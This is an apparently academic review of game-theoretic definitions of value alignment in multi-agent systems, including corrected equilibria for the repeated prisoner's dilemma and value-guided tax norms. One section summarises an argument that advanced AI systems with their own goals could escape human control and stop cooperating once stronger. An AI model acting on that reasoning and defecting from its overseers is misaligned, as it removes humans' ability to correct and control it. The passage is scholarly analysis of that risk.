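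The definition also applies to any value, including personal gain, so two agents that exploit each other at every opportunity can be in alignment equilibrium. One defence of this neutrality is that people do value personal gain, since power and achievement are both on Schwartz's list of values. A neutral definition also lets a designer apply the same test to gain and equality and see where they conflict.

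Because the definition is neutral, it cannot show that a system serves human values. That depends on who chose the preference functions and whether those functions capture what people meant. For example, Montes and Sierra's formula for equality gives mutual defection a perfect score, although both players earn half of what they would by cooperating.

### What motivates an agent and what scores it

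An alignment equilibrium is stable only if each agent acts on the value that its alignment function measures. Montes and Sierra say that the underlying model is separate from the agents' decision-making, and they present this as an advantage because the model then applies to any kind of agent. They are right about scoring, since an observer can score traffic for safety whatever the drivers want. But drivers who want to get home quickly may change how they drive even if none of them could make the road safer alone.

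Suppose two farms share a well, and each can draw water moderately or heavily. Their harvests are:

| | B draws moderately | B draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws moderately** | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
| **A draws heavily** | 9, 3 | 1, 1 |

This is a version of the game Chicken, in which each player wants to be the only one who does not give way. By the formula above, equality scores 1 when the farms do the same thing and 0 otherwise. The pure-strategy equilibria are the two profiles in which the farms match if both care about equality, and the two in which they differ if both care about their harvests. A designer who used the pure-strategy alignment equilibria for equality to predict how harvest-maximising agents would behave would therefore get the outcomes wrong.

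To test alignment among agents that pursue rewards, the designer first finds the equilibria of the game in rewards, then calculates the degree of alignment at each one. Here the two pure equilibria score 0, and a mixed equilibrium, in which each farm draws moderately with probability 2/5, scores 0.52. If the agents have different motives, the first step should use each agent's own motive, and the second should use the value the designer cares about.

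One defence of the original definition is that engineers can try to build agents that act on values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work on "value-aware" agents, which explicitly represent human values and can reason about them. The alignment equilibrium is the right test for such agents if they work as intended.

People do not act on rewards alone. Istrate cites an experiment in which only 30–40% of participants had purely self-regarding preferences. Their motives can also change with circumstances. Colman and colleagues report a study in which participants knew that their partner in a prisoner's dilemma had already defected. When the experimenters had led participants to feel empathy for the partner, 45% cooperated anyway, compared with none in the control group.

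Good behaviour is weak evidence of the motive behind it. Using a distinction from Kant, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* that language models act "in accordance with duty" but not "for the sake of duty", because training teaches them to produce outputs that conform to norms without understanding the norms. This matters in the games above, where two reward-seeking agents get a perfect score for equality when both defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but score 0 in either unmixed equilibrium of the two-farms game.

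### The case for correlated equilibrium

Mossakowski and Grass think Nash equilibrium is the wrong framework for relations between humans and advanced AI. They are concerned with AI systems that might become "subjects" with their own goals and that humans could no longer control. They object that selfish parties often fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even when one exists. They also reject designs in which AI serves human goals while humans ignore the AI's, because a system that gets nothing in return has no robust reason to keep cooperating once it is the stronger party. The alternatives they consider include correlated equilibrium and Berge equilibrium.

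In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept due to Robert Aumann, a neutral device recommends a strategy to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. On the two farms, a coin could decide which farm draws heavily. By disobeying, the farm told to draw heavily would get 6 instead of 9, and the other would get 1 instead of 3. Each farm's expected payoff is 6, compared with 4.2 in the mixed equilibrium, where both farms sometimes draw heavily and nearly empty the well.

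Mossakowski and Grass suggest that scientific risk models, publicly negotiated constitutions and social norms could act as signals between humans and AI. Montes and Sierra use "norm" differently, for rules such as a tax that change what an action leads to. A norm that acts as a signal changes only what the players expect of each other.

Signals can also help agents that already share a value. Two players who care about equality do equally well by both cooperating or both defecting, but if each picks an action at random, they fail to match half the time. Istrate shows that when k agents choose at random among r actions that would be equally good if everyone took them, their expected payoff can fall by a factor of up to rᵏ⁻¹, which is 81 for five agents and three actions. He concludes that definitions of moral equilibrium need to allow for correlated randomness.

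However, a signal cannot produce cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 3 more by defecting whatever the other does, so anyone told to cooperate would do better by disobeying. Coordination also doesn't always promote the value in question. After one season, the coin leaves one farm with three times the harvest of the other, which scores 0 for equality, while the uncoordinated mixed equilibrium scores 0.52. The farms have equal chances, and luck tends to even out over many seasons, but a designer who cares about equality every season would want a different arrangement.

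### The case for Berge equilibrium

The idea of *Berge equilibrium* comes from the mathematician Claude Berge. A profile s\* is a Berge equilibrium if, for every player i,

uᵢ(s\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) for every combination s₋ᵢ of the other players' strategies.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its own strategy, whereas in a Berge equilibrium, no player could do better if the others changed theirs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a Berge equilibrium because a player who cooperates gets 6 if the other cooperates and 0 otherwise. On the farms, the only Berge equilibrium is for both to draw moderately, which gives each a harvest of 6 and scores 1 for equality.

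Haller (2024), in *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*, explains that the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. In Montes and Sierra's terms, they are the alignment equilibria of agents whose only value is the other's gain. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) shows that agents in the prisoner's dilemma can reach the Berge outcome without being completely selfless, provided their mutual altruism is strong enough. With the payoffs used here, cooperating becomes a best reply to either move when each player weights the other's payoff at least half as much as its own.

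Mossakowski and Grass list three conditions for Berge equilibrium. Each party must know what the other wants, each must believe that the other is trying to help it, and breaking trust must have consequences. They concede that current AI development meets none of them. Even developers cannot read an AI system's objectives, the system has no reason to believe that humans are promoting its welfare, and it has no way to respond if they do not. Berge equilibrium is therefore a goal for the relationship, and they propose working toward it by transferring decisions to AI gradually, through negotiation, as parents do with a child.

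Even if all three conditions held, altruism could backfire. In an example from Haller, a couple has one concert ticket. An evening at home together is worth 3 to each, and dinner out together is worth 4. If only one goes out, that person attends the concert and gets 8, while the other gets 2 at home alone. Two selfish partners both go out and get 4 each. Two perfect altruists both stay home so that the other can use the ticket, and get 3 each.

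With three or more players, a Berge equilibrium may not exist even if everyone can randomise. *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (Pykacz, Bytner and Frackiewicz, 2018) gives a game in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other two do. Player 3 has two options, one best for player 1 and the other best for player 2, so player 3 cannot do the best for both. If each player instead maximised the sum of the others' payoffs, Nash's theorem would again guarantee an equilibrium. The possible lack of a Berge equilibrium matters for Mossakowski and Grass's proposal because a society of humans and AI systems has far more than two members.

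Berge equilibrium also depends only on the players' payoffs. Players who help each other may do so at other people's expense, like the petrol stations that keep their prices high together. If the players are humans and AI systems, human interests count, but so do the AI systems' interests, and people outside the game have no protection.

Mossakowski and Grass see more promise in the moral preference hypothesis, which holds that people like to follow their own norms regardless of the monetary consequences. They propose combining a moral term in each party's utility with shared signals, and ask whether stable equilibria would exist. For a finite game, Nash's theorem already guarantees at least one, because a moral term changes only the payoffs. How good that equilibrium would be for humans depends on the norms the AI systems had formed.

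## The alignment equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Montes and Sierra applied their definition to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 9, 3 and 0. They presented this work at a workshop in 2020 and published it in 2021. Two agents, α and β, start with nothing and play ten rounds, with no tax or other norm in force. For each pair of strategies, Montes and Sierra sampled 10,000 games, averaged the preferences over all the rounds, and identified the equilibria from plots of the results.

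The game is small enough to solve exactly, without sampling. The exact solution confirms some of the equilibria they reported and contradicts others. Except in the two tables of reported equilibria, the scores and rewards below come from this solution, not their chapter.

### Scoring equality and gain

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini index. For two agents with wealth x and y, it is

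GI = |x − y| / (2(x + y)),

which is 0 when they are equally rich and ½ when one of them has everything. The equality formula that Montes and Sierra use, 1 − 2|x − y| / (x + y), equals 1 − 4·GI. The multiplier of 4 works only for two agents. With three, the index can reach 2/3, and the formula would give −5/3.

Sierra and colleagues had scored the change in equality from one state to the next. Montes and Sierra instead scored the level of equality, because their game begins in perfect equality and they wanted to follow any disparity that developed. This also avoids dividing zero by zero, since the two agents together earn at least 6 in the first round.

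In this game, a lone cooperator falls behind by 9, and any other combination of moves leaves the gap as it was. The gap is therefore always 9 times the difference between the number of times each agent has cooperated. Total wealth grows by 6 per round, plus 3 for each act of cooperation. So after t rounds, in which α has cooperated a times and β has cooperated b times, the equality score is

1 − 6|a − b| / (2t + a + b).

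Montes and Sierra score personal gain by ranking the four possible rewards and spacing their scores evenly from −1 to 1. They intend this to represent greed, so the score depends only on the latest reward, however rich the agent already is.

They say their formulas are less sensitive to the choice of payoffs than the earlier ones. This is true of gain, which depends only on a ranking. If a lone defector earned 90 instead of 9, the score would still be 1. But the equality score depends on the amounts. If every payoff were 100 higher, selfish players would have the same incentives, but a lone defection in the first round would leave the agents with 109 and 100 and score about 0.91 instead of −1.

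### Agents that cooperate with fixed probabilities

Instead of searching all possible strategies, Montes and Sierra looked at two small families. In the simpler one, α cooperates with probability p in every round and β with probability q, whatever has happened before. They reported these equilibria:

| α's value | β's value | Alignment equilibrium | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Any p = q | Some are |
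| Gain | Gain | p = q = 0 | No |
| Gain | Equality | p = q = 0 | No |

When both agents value gain, α's expected reward of 3 − 3p + 6q per round gives it a degree of alignment of

−1/3 + (4q − 2p)/3.

Both agents therefore always defect, as in a single round, and each scores −1/3, although each would score 1/3 if both always cooperated. In the formula, each agent's score depends twice as much on the other agent's probability as on its own. The formula holds for any number of rounds because every round has the same expected reward.

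If α values gain and β values equality, the one-round result also carries over: α never cooperates, and β matches it.

Both results still hold if the agents may use any strategy. Against an opponent that always defects, no strategy earns more than always defecting, and an agent with an equality score of 1 cannot raise its score any further.

### Is matching the other agent enough?

When both agents value equality, Montes and Sierra find an equilibrium wherever p = q. They reason that if β cooperates with a given probability, α scores highest by cooperating with the same probability. They add that the result encourages an agent to behave like its peer rather than to cooperate more.

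In a single round, where the expected score is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), this is wrong for almost every value of p. If β cooperates with probability 0.8, α gets 0.36 by copying that probability and 0.6 by always cooperating. α does better by always making β's more likely move than by copying β's probability, because two agents that randomise separately often make different moves. The one-round game has only three equilibria: both always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate half the time.

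Playing more rounds gives chance differences time to even out. The table below keeps β at 0.8 and compares copying with constant cooperation.

| Rounds | α cooperates with probability 0.8 | α always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

In the two-round game, for example, copying has an expected score of 0.36 after the first round and about 0.52 after the second, which average to 0.44. Constant cooperation scores 0.60 and then about 0.65. Even in the ten-round game that Montes and Sierra simulated, α scores about 0.015 higher by always cooperating, so the profile with both agents at 0.8 is not an equilibrium. A difference that small is easy to miss on a plot of 10 × 10 pairs of probabilities.

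By 100 rounds, copying is far better than constant cooperation but still not quite a best reply, because the agents share one score and swapping their probabilities does not change it. Starting from p = q, a small increase by α therefore has the same effect as an equal increase by β, and if both make it, the effect is about twice as large. At an equilibrium strictly between 0 and 1, a small change by one agent must have no first-order effect on the score, so a small change by both has none either.

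Yet the score changes along the line p = q. It is 1 when both agents always defect or both always cooperate, and below 1 when they randomise. For a fixed number of rounds, the score is a polynomial in p, so its slope is zero at only finitely many points. Therefore, at most finitely many profiles on the line are equilibria. If both agents cooperate with probability 0.8, each would raise the shared score by cooperating slightly more often, contrary to Montes and Sierra's remark that equality gives an agent no reason to do so.

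The continuum becomes exact only in the limit. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which each agent has cooperated approaches its probability, and the equality score approaches

1 − 6|p − q| / (2 + p + q).

This is 1, its maximum, whenever p = q. The reported result is therefore a good approximation for long games, in which an agent gains almost nothing by moving off the line. For short games, only the two ends of the line are reliably stable, and those are also the only profiles with Pareto optimal alignment.

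### When one agent reacts to the other

In the other family of strategies, β still cooperates with a fixed probability q, but α responds to the previous round. α tosses a coin for its opening move and then follows one of three rules:

- *Tit-for-tat*: repeat β's previous move.
- *Mostly cooperate*: defect if both agents defected in the previous round, and otherwise cooperate.
- *Mostly defect*: cooperate if both agents cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defect.

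Montes and Sierra gave only one agent a rule like this so that the first round would not determine the whole game. They reported these equilibria:

| α's value | β's value | α's strategy | β's probability | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | q = 1 | Yes |
| Gain | Gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | q = 0 | No |
| Gain | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | q = 0 | No |
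| Equality | Gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | q = 1 | Yes |

The "mostly cooperate" and "mostly defect" rules are more rigid than their names suggest. Under "mostly cooperate", α defects only if it defected in the round before, so once it has cooperated it never defects again. Under "mostly defect", α cooperates only if it cooperated in the round before, so a single defection by either agent makes α defect for the rest of the game.

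These are the expected equality scores and total rewards over ten rounds when β makes the same move every time:

| α's strategy | β's moves | Equality score | α's total reward | β's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 0.65 | 28.5 | 33 |
| Mostly cooperate | Always defects | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| Mostly defect | Always defects | 0.65 | 28.5 | 33 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 0.74 | 61.5 | 57 |
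| Mostly cooperate | Always cooperates | 0.74 | 61.5 | 57 |
| Mostly defect | Always cooperates | 0 | 75 | 30 |

The reward totals can stand in for alignment with gain, since the two rise together.

An α that values gain does best by cooperating as rarely as possible, so "mostly defect" is its best rule for any q. Tit-for-tat does equally well only if β never cooperates. Against "mostly defect", β also does best by never cooperating, whichever value it holds. If β cooperates most of the time but not always, α defects permanently after β's first defection, and β then keeps cooperating without α ever cooperating in return. At q = 0.7, β's expected total is only about 19.

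An α that values equality does best with tit-for-tat. Because α copies β's previous move, the number of times each has cooperated never differs by more than one. This keeps α's equality score between 0.65 and 0.74 for every q, which explains the nearly flat line that Montes and Sierra found. The score is highest when β always cooperates, because a difference of one defection matters less when both agents are richer. A β that values equality therefore always cooperates with tit-for-tat, and so does a β that values gain, because α will reciprocate in the next round.

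### Which of the reported equilibria hold

Montes and Sierra state a correct test for reading an equilibrium off their plots. With q fixed, α must be unable to do better by changing its rule, and with α's rule fixed, q must be at the highest point on β's curve. Three of the eight strategy pairs in their table fail this test.

One failure is the profile in which α plays tit-for-tat, β cooperates with probability q = 0, and both agents value gain. After the first round, α also cooperates with probability q, so β's expected reward per round is 3 − 3q + 6q = 3q + 3, which rises with q. Over the whole game, β would get 57 by always cooperating instead of 33. Montes and Sierra plot this rise and describe it as linear. They also point out that both agents could improve if α followed tit-for-tat and β cooperated more. But α already follows tit-for-tat in this profile, so β can make the improvement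 alone.

Tit-for-tat with q = 0 also fails when α values gain and β values equality. β would raise the equality score from 0.65 to 0.74 by always cooperating.

The remaining failure is "mostly cooperate" with q = 1 when α values equality and β values gain. As long as q is above zero, α soon cooperates permanently. β then earns 6 when it cooperates and 9 when it defects, an average of 9 − 3q per round. β does best when it cooperates with probability about 0.29, which is enough to start α cooperating early in most games and raises β's expected total from 57 to 71. In the plot, too, β's curve peaks at a low probability of cooperation.

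All three mistakes come from treating rules as interchangeable because they produce identical moves against a particular β. Montes and Sierra do this with tit-for-tat and "mostly defect" when β never cooperates, and with tit-for-tat and "mostly cooperate" when β always cooperates. But an equilibrium also depends on what would happen if somebody deviated, and these rules respond differently to deviations. Tit-for-tat rewards a β that starts to cooperate, while "mostly defect" exploits it.

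The table also omits the equilibrium of "mostly defect" with q = 0, which meets the definition in both cases where α values equality. While β always defects, α cannot improve on 0.65, because tit-for-tat gives the same score and "mostly cooperate" gives 0. β cannot do better either, because always cooperating against "mostly defect" would lower the equality score to 0 and its own total reward from 33 to 30. Choosing a probability in between does not help with either value.

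With these corrections, the table becomes:

| α's value | β's value | Equilibria with q = 1 | Equilibria with q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat, mostly cooperate | Mostly defect |
| Gain | Gain | None | Mostly defect |
| Gain | Equality | None | Mostly defect |
| Equality | Gain | Tit-for-tat | Mostly defect |

The reported answers on Pareto optimality remain correct for the pairs that survive, but the two added equilibria are not Pareto optimal. When both agents value equality and α has a rule that responds to β, persistent cooperation is the better of two stable outcomes, whereas Montes and Sierra conclude that it is the only one. Agents that begin in the worse outcome have no reason to leave it, which weakens one of the chapter's more hopeful findings.

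### If the agents could use any strategy

These profiles are equilibria only when the agents must choose from a short list of strategies. If the agents could use any rule for playing ten rounds, none of the profiles in the corrected table would be an equilibrium, because α would do better without its opening coin toss. Against a β that always cooperates, an equality-minded α would score 1 by cooperating from the start, instead of 0.74. Against a β that always defects, a gain-seeking α would earn 30 by defecting from the start, instead of 28.5.

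This is easy to repair by letting α open with the move that β always makes. Mutual defection is then an equilibrium for all four combinations of values. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both agents value equality, but not if either values gain, because that agent would defect in the tenth round. In the experiment, β could not defect in the tenth round alone because it had to use the same probability in every round.

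Cooperation between an equality-minded α and a gain-seeking β depends on β being too simple to exploit the last round. A game with no known final round would support this cooperation better, because a selfish agent's best reply to tit-for-tat can then be to cooperate.

### Whose value decides the outcome

Montes and Sierra observe that when one agent, α, reacts and the other, β, plays at random, the equilibrium depends only on α's value. Both agents end up defecting if α values gain and cooperating if α values equality. They attribute this to α playing the "more conscious" strategy.

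The corrected table supports half of this claim. A gain-seeking α forces mutual defection, but an equality-minded α only makes cooperation possible. A single gain-seeker is enough to make both agents defect, even when both use fixed probabilities and so don't react to anything.

A better explanation is that, when both probabilities are fixed, a gain-seeker has the same best choice whatever the other agent does, while an agent that values equality wants to match the other and so follows the gain-seeker's choice. An agent built to value equality may therefore behave very differently among agents with other values than it did in tests with copies of itself.

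The equality score would not reveal the difference, because it is a perfect 1 whether both agents always cooperate or always defect. This comes from the Gini index itself, not from how Montes and Sierra used it. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019), which studies how games change when players can choose between them, also uses the index and notes that equal payoffs count as equal "whether all high or all low". It pairs the index with another measure, the share of games in which both players rank the same outcome highest.

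If both agents value equality, requiring Pareto optimality does not rule out mutual defection, because mutual defection already has the maximum score of 1. The score has to include something other than equality. Sierra and colleagues' model allows this by combining several values into one preference, an option that Montes and Sierra mention but do not use.

Suppose each agent's preference in a single round gives weight w to equality and 1 − w to its own gain. At w = ½, mutual cooperation scores 2/3 for each agent and mutual defection 1/3, so mutual defection is no longer Pareto optimal. A lone defector scores 0 and a lone cooperator −1. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when w is at least ¼, since a lone defector then loses at least as much in equality as it gains in reward. But mutual defection is an equilibrium at every weight, because a lone cooperator gets the lowest possible score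 on both values.

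## Choosing norms for a value, and the balance between norms and values

When no norm is in force, agents that value gain will defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A designer who cannot change what agents value can still change the norms they act under. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, proposed a method for searching for the norms that best serve a chosen value. Their longer 2022 version also searches for norms that serve two values at once.

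### Searching for the best norms

The designer begins by listing the variables that describe the state of the system, then writes norms that contain adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate. For each value v, the designer also writes a function f_v that scores any state from −1 to 1. A search algorithm then looks for the numbers that maximise

Algn(N, v) = the expected value of f_v(final state),

where N is the whole set of norms with every number filled in.

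The degree of alignment in the earlier tax experiment was an average over every transition, but this version depends only on the final state. A policy that impoverished everyone for nine years and restored their wealth in the tenth would get the highest score. Montes and Sierra mention averaging over all the states, or taking the worst one, as alternatives. In their example, the score is also based on the standards of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, whereas the original model was based on each agent's own preferences.

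The example is a society of 200 agents whose wealth starts at random between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax. In each round, the model ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Four norms apply:

- n₁ sets each group's tax rate, as a share of wealth.
- n₂ divides the tax fund among the groups, after the fund has grown by 5%.
- n₃ sets the probability of catching an evader, up to a half.
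- n₄ sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Montes and Sierra score equality as 1 − 2·GI, where GI is the Gini index. They take fairness to mean that evaders end up poor, and score it as 2P − 1, where P is the proportion of evaders in the poorest group. They combine the two values by multiplying their scores, and make the product negative if both scores are negative.

They search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidate sets of norms. It repeatedly picks high-scoring candidates as parents and blends their numbers to produce new ones. Each score is an average over 500 simulated histories of ten rounds. The results, with groups listed from poorest to richest, were:

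| Norms chosen for | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Chance of catching | Fine | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0 for all | 20 each | 0% | 0% | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Both (product) | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
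| Both (lower score) | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The equality norms are close to a flat tax with equal payouts, whose effect we can calculate by hand. If there were no evaders and everyone paid 25%, the Gini index would fall by about 26% per round, from 1/3 to about 0.017 after ten rounds, for a score of 0.97. The search stops once it finds a score above 0.9, so its norms for equality and for fairness are good but not necessarily the best, and the exact percentages mean little.

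A tax that took everyone's entire wealth each round and shared it out equally would also pass that threshold, scoring about 0.91 if the authorities caught half the evaders each time. The model includes no drawbacks to such a tax, and because new wealth comes only from the fund's growth, higher taxes make the society richer.

The fairness norms put more than 96% of evaders in the poorest group. They tax the richest groups heavily, direct most of the money to the middle, and let almost no money into or out of the poorest group. But that group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the people trapped there have paid all their taxes. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, and the formula for fairness used in the search does not penalize this.

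### How much each norm contributes

A designer may want to know how much each of several norms contributes to alignment. Montes and Sierra measure this with the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A norm's Shapley value is the change in alignment from adding it when the norms are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

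Suppose a town has a speed limit and speed cameras, and their alignment with safety is:

| | No cameras | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **No speed limit** | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Speed limit** | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The limit adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The cameras add nothing if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so theirs is 0.2. Shapley values always add up to the whole improvement, which here is 0.7, from −0.2 to 0.5.

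Removing a norm from the simulated society means resetting its numbers to those in the "no norms" row above. The reported Shapley values are:

| Norms chosen for | Taxes (n₁) | Redistribution (n₂) | Catching (n₃) | Fine (n₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Both (product) | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Montes and Sierra wrongly infer from the first row that inequality falls when the authorities collect the taxes, and that paying the money back out matters little. If two agents with 20 and 80 pay a flat tax of 25%, they are left with 15 and 60, and the Gini index is still 0.3. It falls to 0.225 only when each receives half of the fund.

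Redistribution scores low because the "no norms" baseline already divides the fund equally. The Shapley value of n₂ therefore measures only the effect of departing from equal shares, and the effect of the equal payouts is attributed to the taxes that fund them.

The zero in the last row is also ambiguous, because a norm can have a Shapley value of zero if it never changes anything or if it helps when added in some orders and does harm in others. Montes and Sierra checked whether adding a norm ever lowers alignment and found that it does for the fairness norms and the combined norms. A likely reason is that when evaders have no chance of being caught, taxes make them richer, since they receive payouts without paying in.

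The last row also casts doubt on the reported alignment of 0.66 for the two values combined. The baseline scores −0.22, so the four Shapley values should add up to 0.88. Montes and Sierra report that total, but the values they print add up to 0.83, which would fit an alignment of about 0.61. Multiplying the separate scores for equality and fairness gives 0.62, and for the other three sets of norms that product is within about 0.01 of the reported figure. A search that keeps the candidate with the highest simulated score tends to pick one whose score was inflated by chance, so the true figure is probably nearer 0.62.

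### Whether norms can serve two values at once

Two values are *compatible to degree d* under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least d. The highest such d is the lower of the two alignment scores. For equality and fairness, it is −0.28 under the equality norms, 0.60 under the fairness norms and 0.71 under the norms that maximise the product of the two scores. In Schwartz's theory, some values tend to conflict with others, but in this model whether equality and fairness conflict depends on the tax code.

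Montes and Sierra also searched for the norms with the highest compatibility, which gave 0.74 for both values. Compared with the norms that maximise the product, these norms raise equality by 0.03 and lower fairness by 0.14. Montes and Sierra concede that this is arguably not much of an improvement.

Taking the lower score only makes sense if the two scales are comparable. A score of 0.74 means a Gini index of 0.13 for equality and 87% of evaders in the poorest group for fairness, and there is no reason to treat these outcomes as equally good. The zero points are also arbitrary. Montes and Sierra call the values very incompatible under the equality norms because fairness scores −0.28, but fairness scores −0.59 with no norms. The equality norms therefore raise the scores for both values compared with having no norms.

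A designer can keep the values separate, instead of merging them into one score, and choose among the possible trade-offs. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, use multi-objective evolutionary algorithms, which suit this approach. They also criticise earlier work for ignoring differences between agents.

### When agents respond to the norms

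Nobody in the simulated society changes their behavior in response to the norms. The evaders evade however high the fine is, and the other 190 agents pay however high the tax is. Montes and Sierra designed the agents this way to keep the example simple. They say the method would also work for agents that reason, and they expect the best norms to depend on how those agents reason.

Self-interested agents would not behave as the model assumes. Under the equality norms, evaders face a 44% chance of being caught and a fine of 61%, though the description does not specify whether this is a share of the unpaid tax or of the evader's wealth. If it is a share of the tax, an evader pays on average 0.44 × 1.61 ≈ 0.71 of what it owes, so evading is cheaper than paying and the 190 honest agents have a reason to evade too. Even the harshest norms the model allows, a 50% chance of being caught and a 100%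 fine, would only make evading cost as much as paying.

If the fine is a share of wealth, an evader in the middle group pays on average 0.44 × (0.26 + 0.61) ≈ 0.38 of its wealth, while the tax is 0.26. Evading costs more than paying in every group, so the ten evaders have a reason to stop. On either reading, the alignment of 0.95 comes from a mix of payers and evaders that would not last.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 9, 3 and 0 shows how badly a search can go wrong when it ignores such responses. Suppose the designer wants the players to be as well off as possible. The table gives each player's reward per round, first when both players move at random and then in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The taxes come from Sierra and colleagues' experiment.

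| Norm | Both move at random | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | 4.5 | 3 (both defect) |
| Flat tax of a third | 3 | 2 (both defect) |
| Incremental tax | 2.5 | 3 (both defect) |
| Fine of 4 for defecting | 2.5 | 6 (both cooperate) |

With random players, the fine ties for last place. With players who respond to it, the fine comes first, and nobody ever pays it.

Defecting remains the better reply under both taxes, so neither changes anyone's choice. But the incremental tax removes the dilemma by taking away the reward for cooperating. Under it, mutual cooperation gives the players no more than mutual defection does, so no outcome is better for both players than mutual defection, and mutual defection is Pareto optimal.

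A fine of F reduces the gain from defecting to 3 − F, whatever the other player does. While F is below 3, both players still defect and each gets 3 − F, so raising the fine makes them worse off. Once F exceeds 3, both cooperate and each gets 6. A search that raised the fine from zero in small steps and kept only improvements would therefore never reach a fine above 3. Testing fines on players who act at random would rule out every fine, because any fine lowers their average reward, which is 4.5 − F/2. If the authorities catch only half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 6 to make both players cooperate.

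The effect of a tax also depends on where the money goes. Suppose a flat tax takes a share τ of every gain and the players split the proceeds equally. If they make the same move, each gets back what it paid. If only one defects, the defector ends up with 9 − 4.5τ and the cooperator with 4.5τ. Defecting therefore yields 3 − 4.5τ more than cooperating against either move, so cooperating is the better reply when the rate is above two-thirds. Without the payouts, the same tax would not change anyone's choice unless the rate were 100%.

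Software can help designers predict these responses. *A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Montes, 2021) describes a language for writing rules and a program that turns them into a game of successive moves. A designer can then use game theory to predict which outcomes the rules encourage, and score how well those outcomes serve a value. If the game has several equilibria, the designer still has to decide which one to score.

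Agents can respond only to norms they know about. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether an agent can discover hidden norms. A newcomer enters a grid world governed by one of 50 norms, such as limits on which locations an agent may enter. It has to infer the norm from other agents' behavior and from public sanctions for violations, while completing its own task.

### When values change as well

In all of these examples, values stay fixed while the designer adjusts the norms. Ajmeri and colleagues consider societies in which both change. Each *actor* in these societies consists of an artificial agent and its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent represents the principal's values. The principal is accountable for what the agent does, and this accountability increases with the agent's autonomy.

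Such a society is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its members' values and its norms agree, so that actors can follow both. Ajmeri and colleagues list six ways in which this agreement can fail, with examples from a pandemic:

| Conflict between | Example |
|---|---|
| An actor's actions and its own values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
| An actor's actions and a norm | Someone does not wear a mask |
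| An actor's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for people who object to it |
| An actor's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who do not wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule outlives the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Two processes can restore agreement. One is *norm revision*, in which the organisation that governs the society changes its norms. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes relaxing norms, strengthening them and altering them in other ways. Ajmeri and colleagues object that existing methods often revise norms only to make them more effective or to increase compliance. High compliance could mean that people accept a norm or that they fear the penalty, and the researchers want measures that distinguish acceptance from fear.

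They also want algorithms that propose revisions, but these may be hard to provide for large systems. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to find norms that correctly classify recorded behaviour as good or bad, or to revise existing norms as little as possible so that they do, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

The other process is *value reflection*, in which an actor reconsiders how much each value matters to it or notices a preference it had overlooked. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that without reflection, organisations would have to keep adjusting their norms to members' passing demands or impose increasingly rigid and complex ones.

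They expect *tipping points* in both directions. At one, shifts in values force a change in the norms, for example when people lose confidence that the organisation can protect their security and stop following its rules. At the other, a successful norm permanently changes people's values. The environment, the norms and the values also each change on their own timescale. If norms and values lag behind the environment, people stop trusting the norms, but if they change too fast, people cannot coordinate.

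Ajmeri and colleagues present all of this as a research agenda. They give no formal definition of value-norm equilibrium, report no experiment, and leave the measures of misalignment and the tipping points for others to work out.

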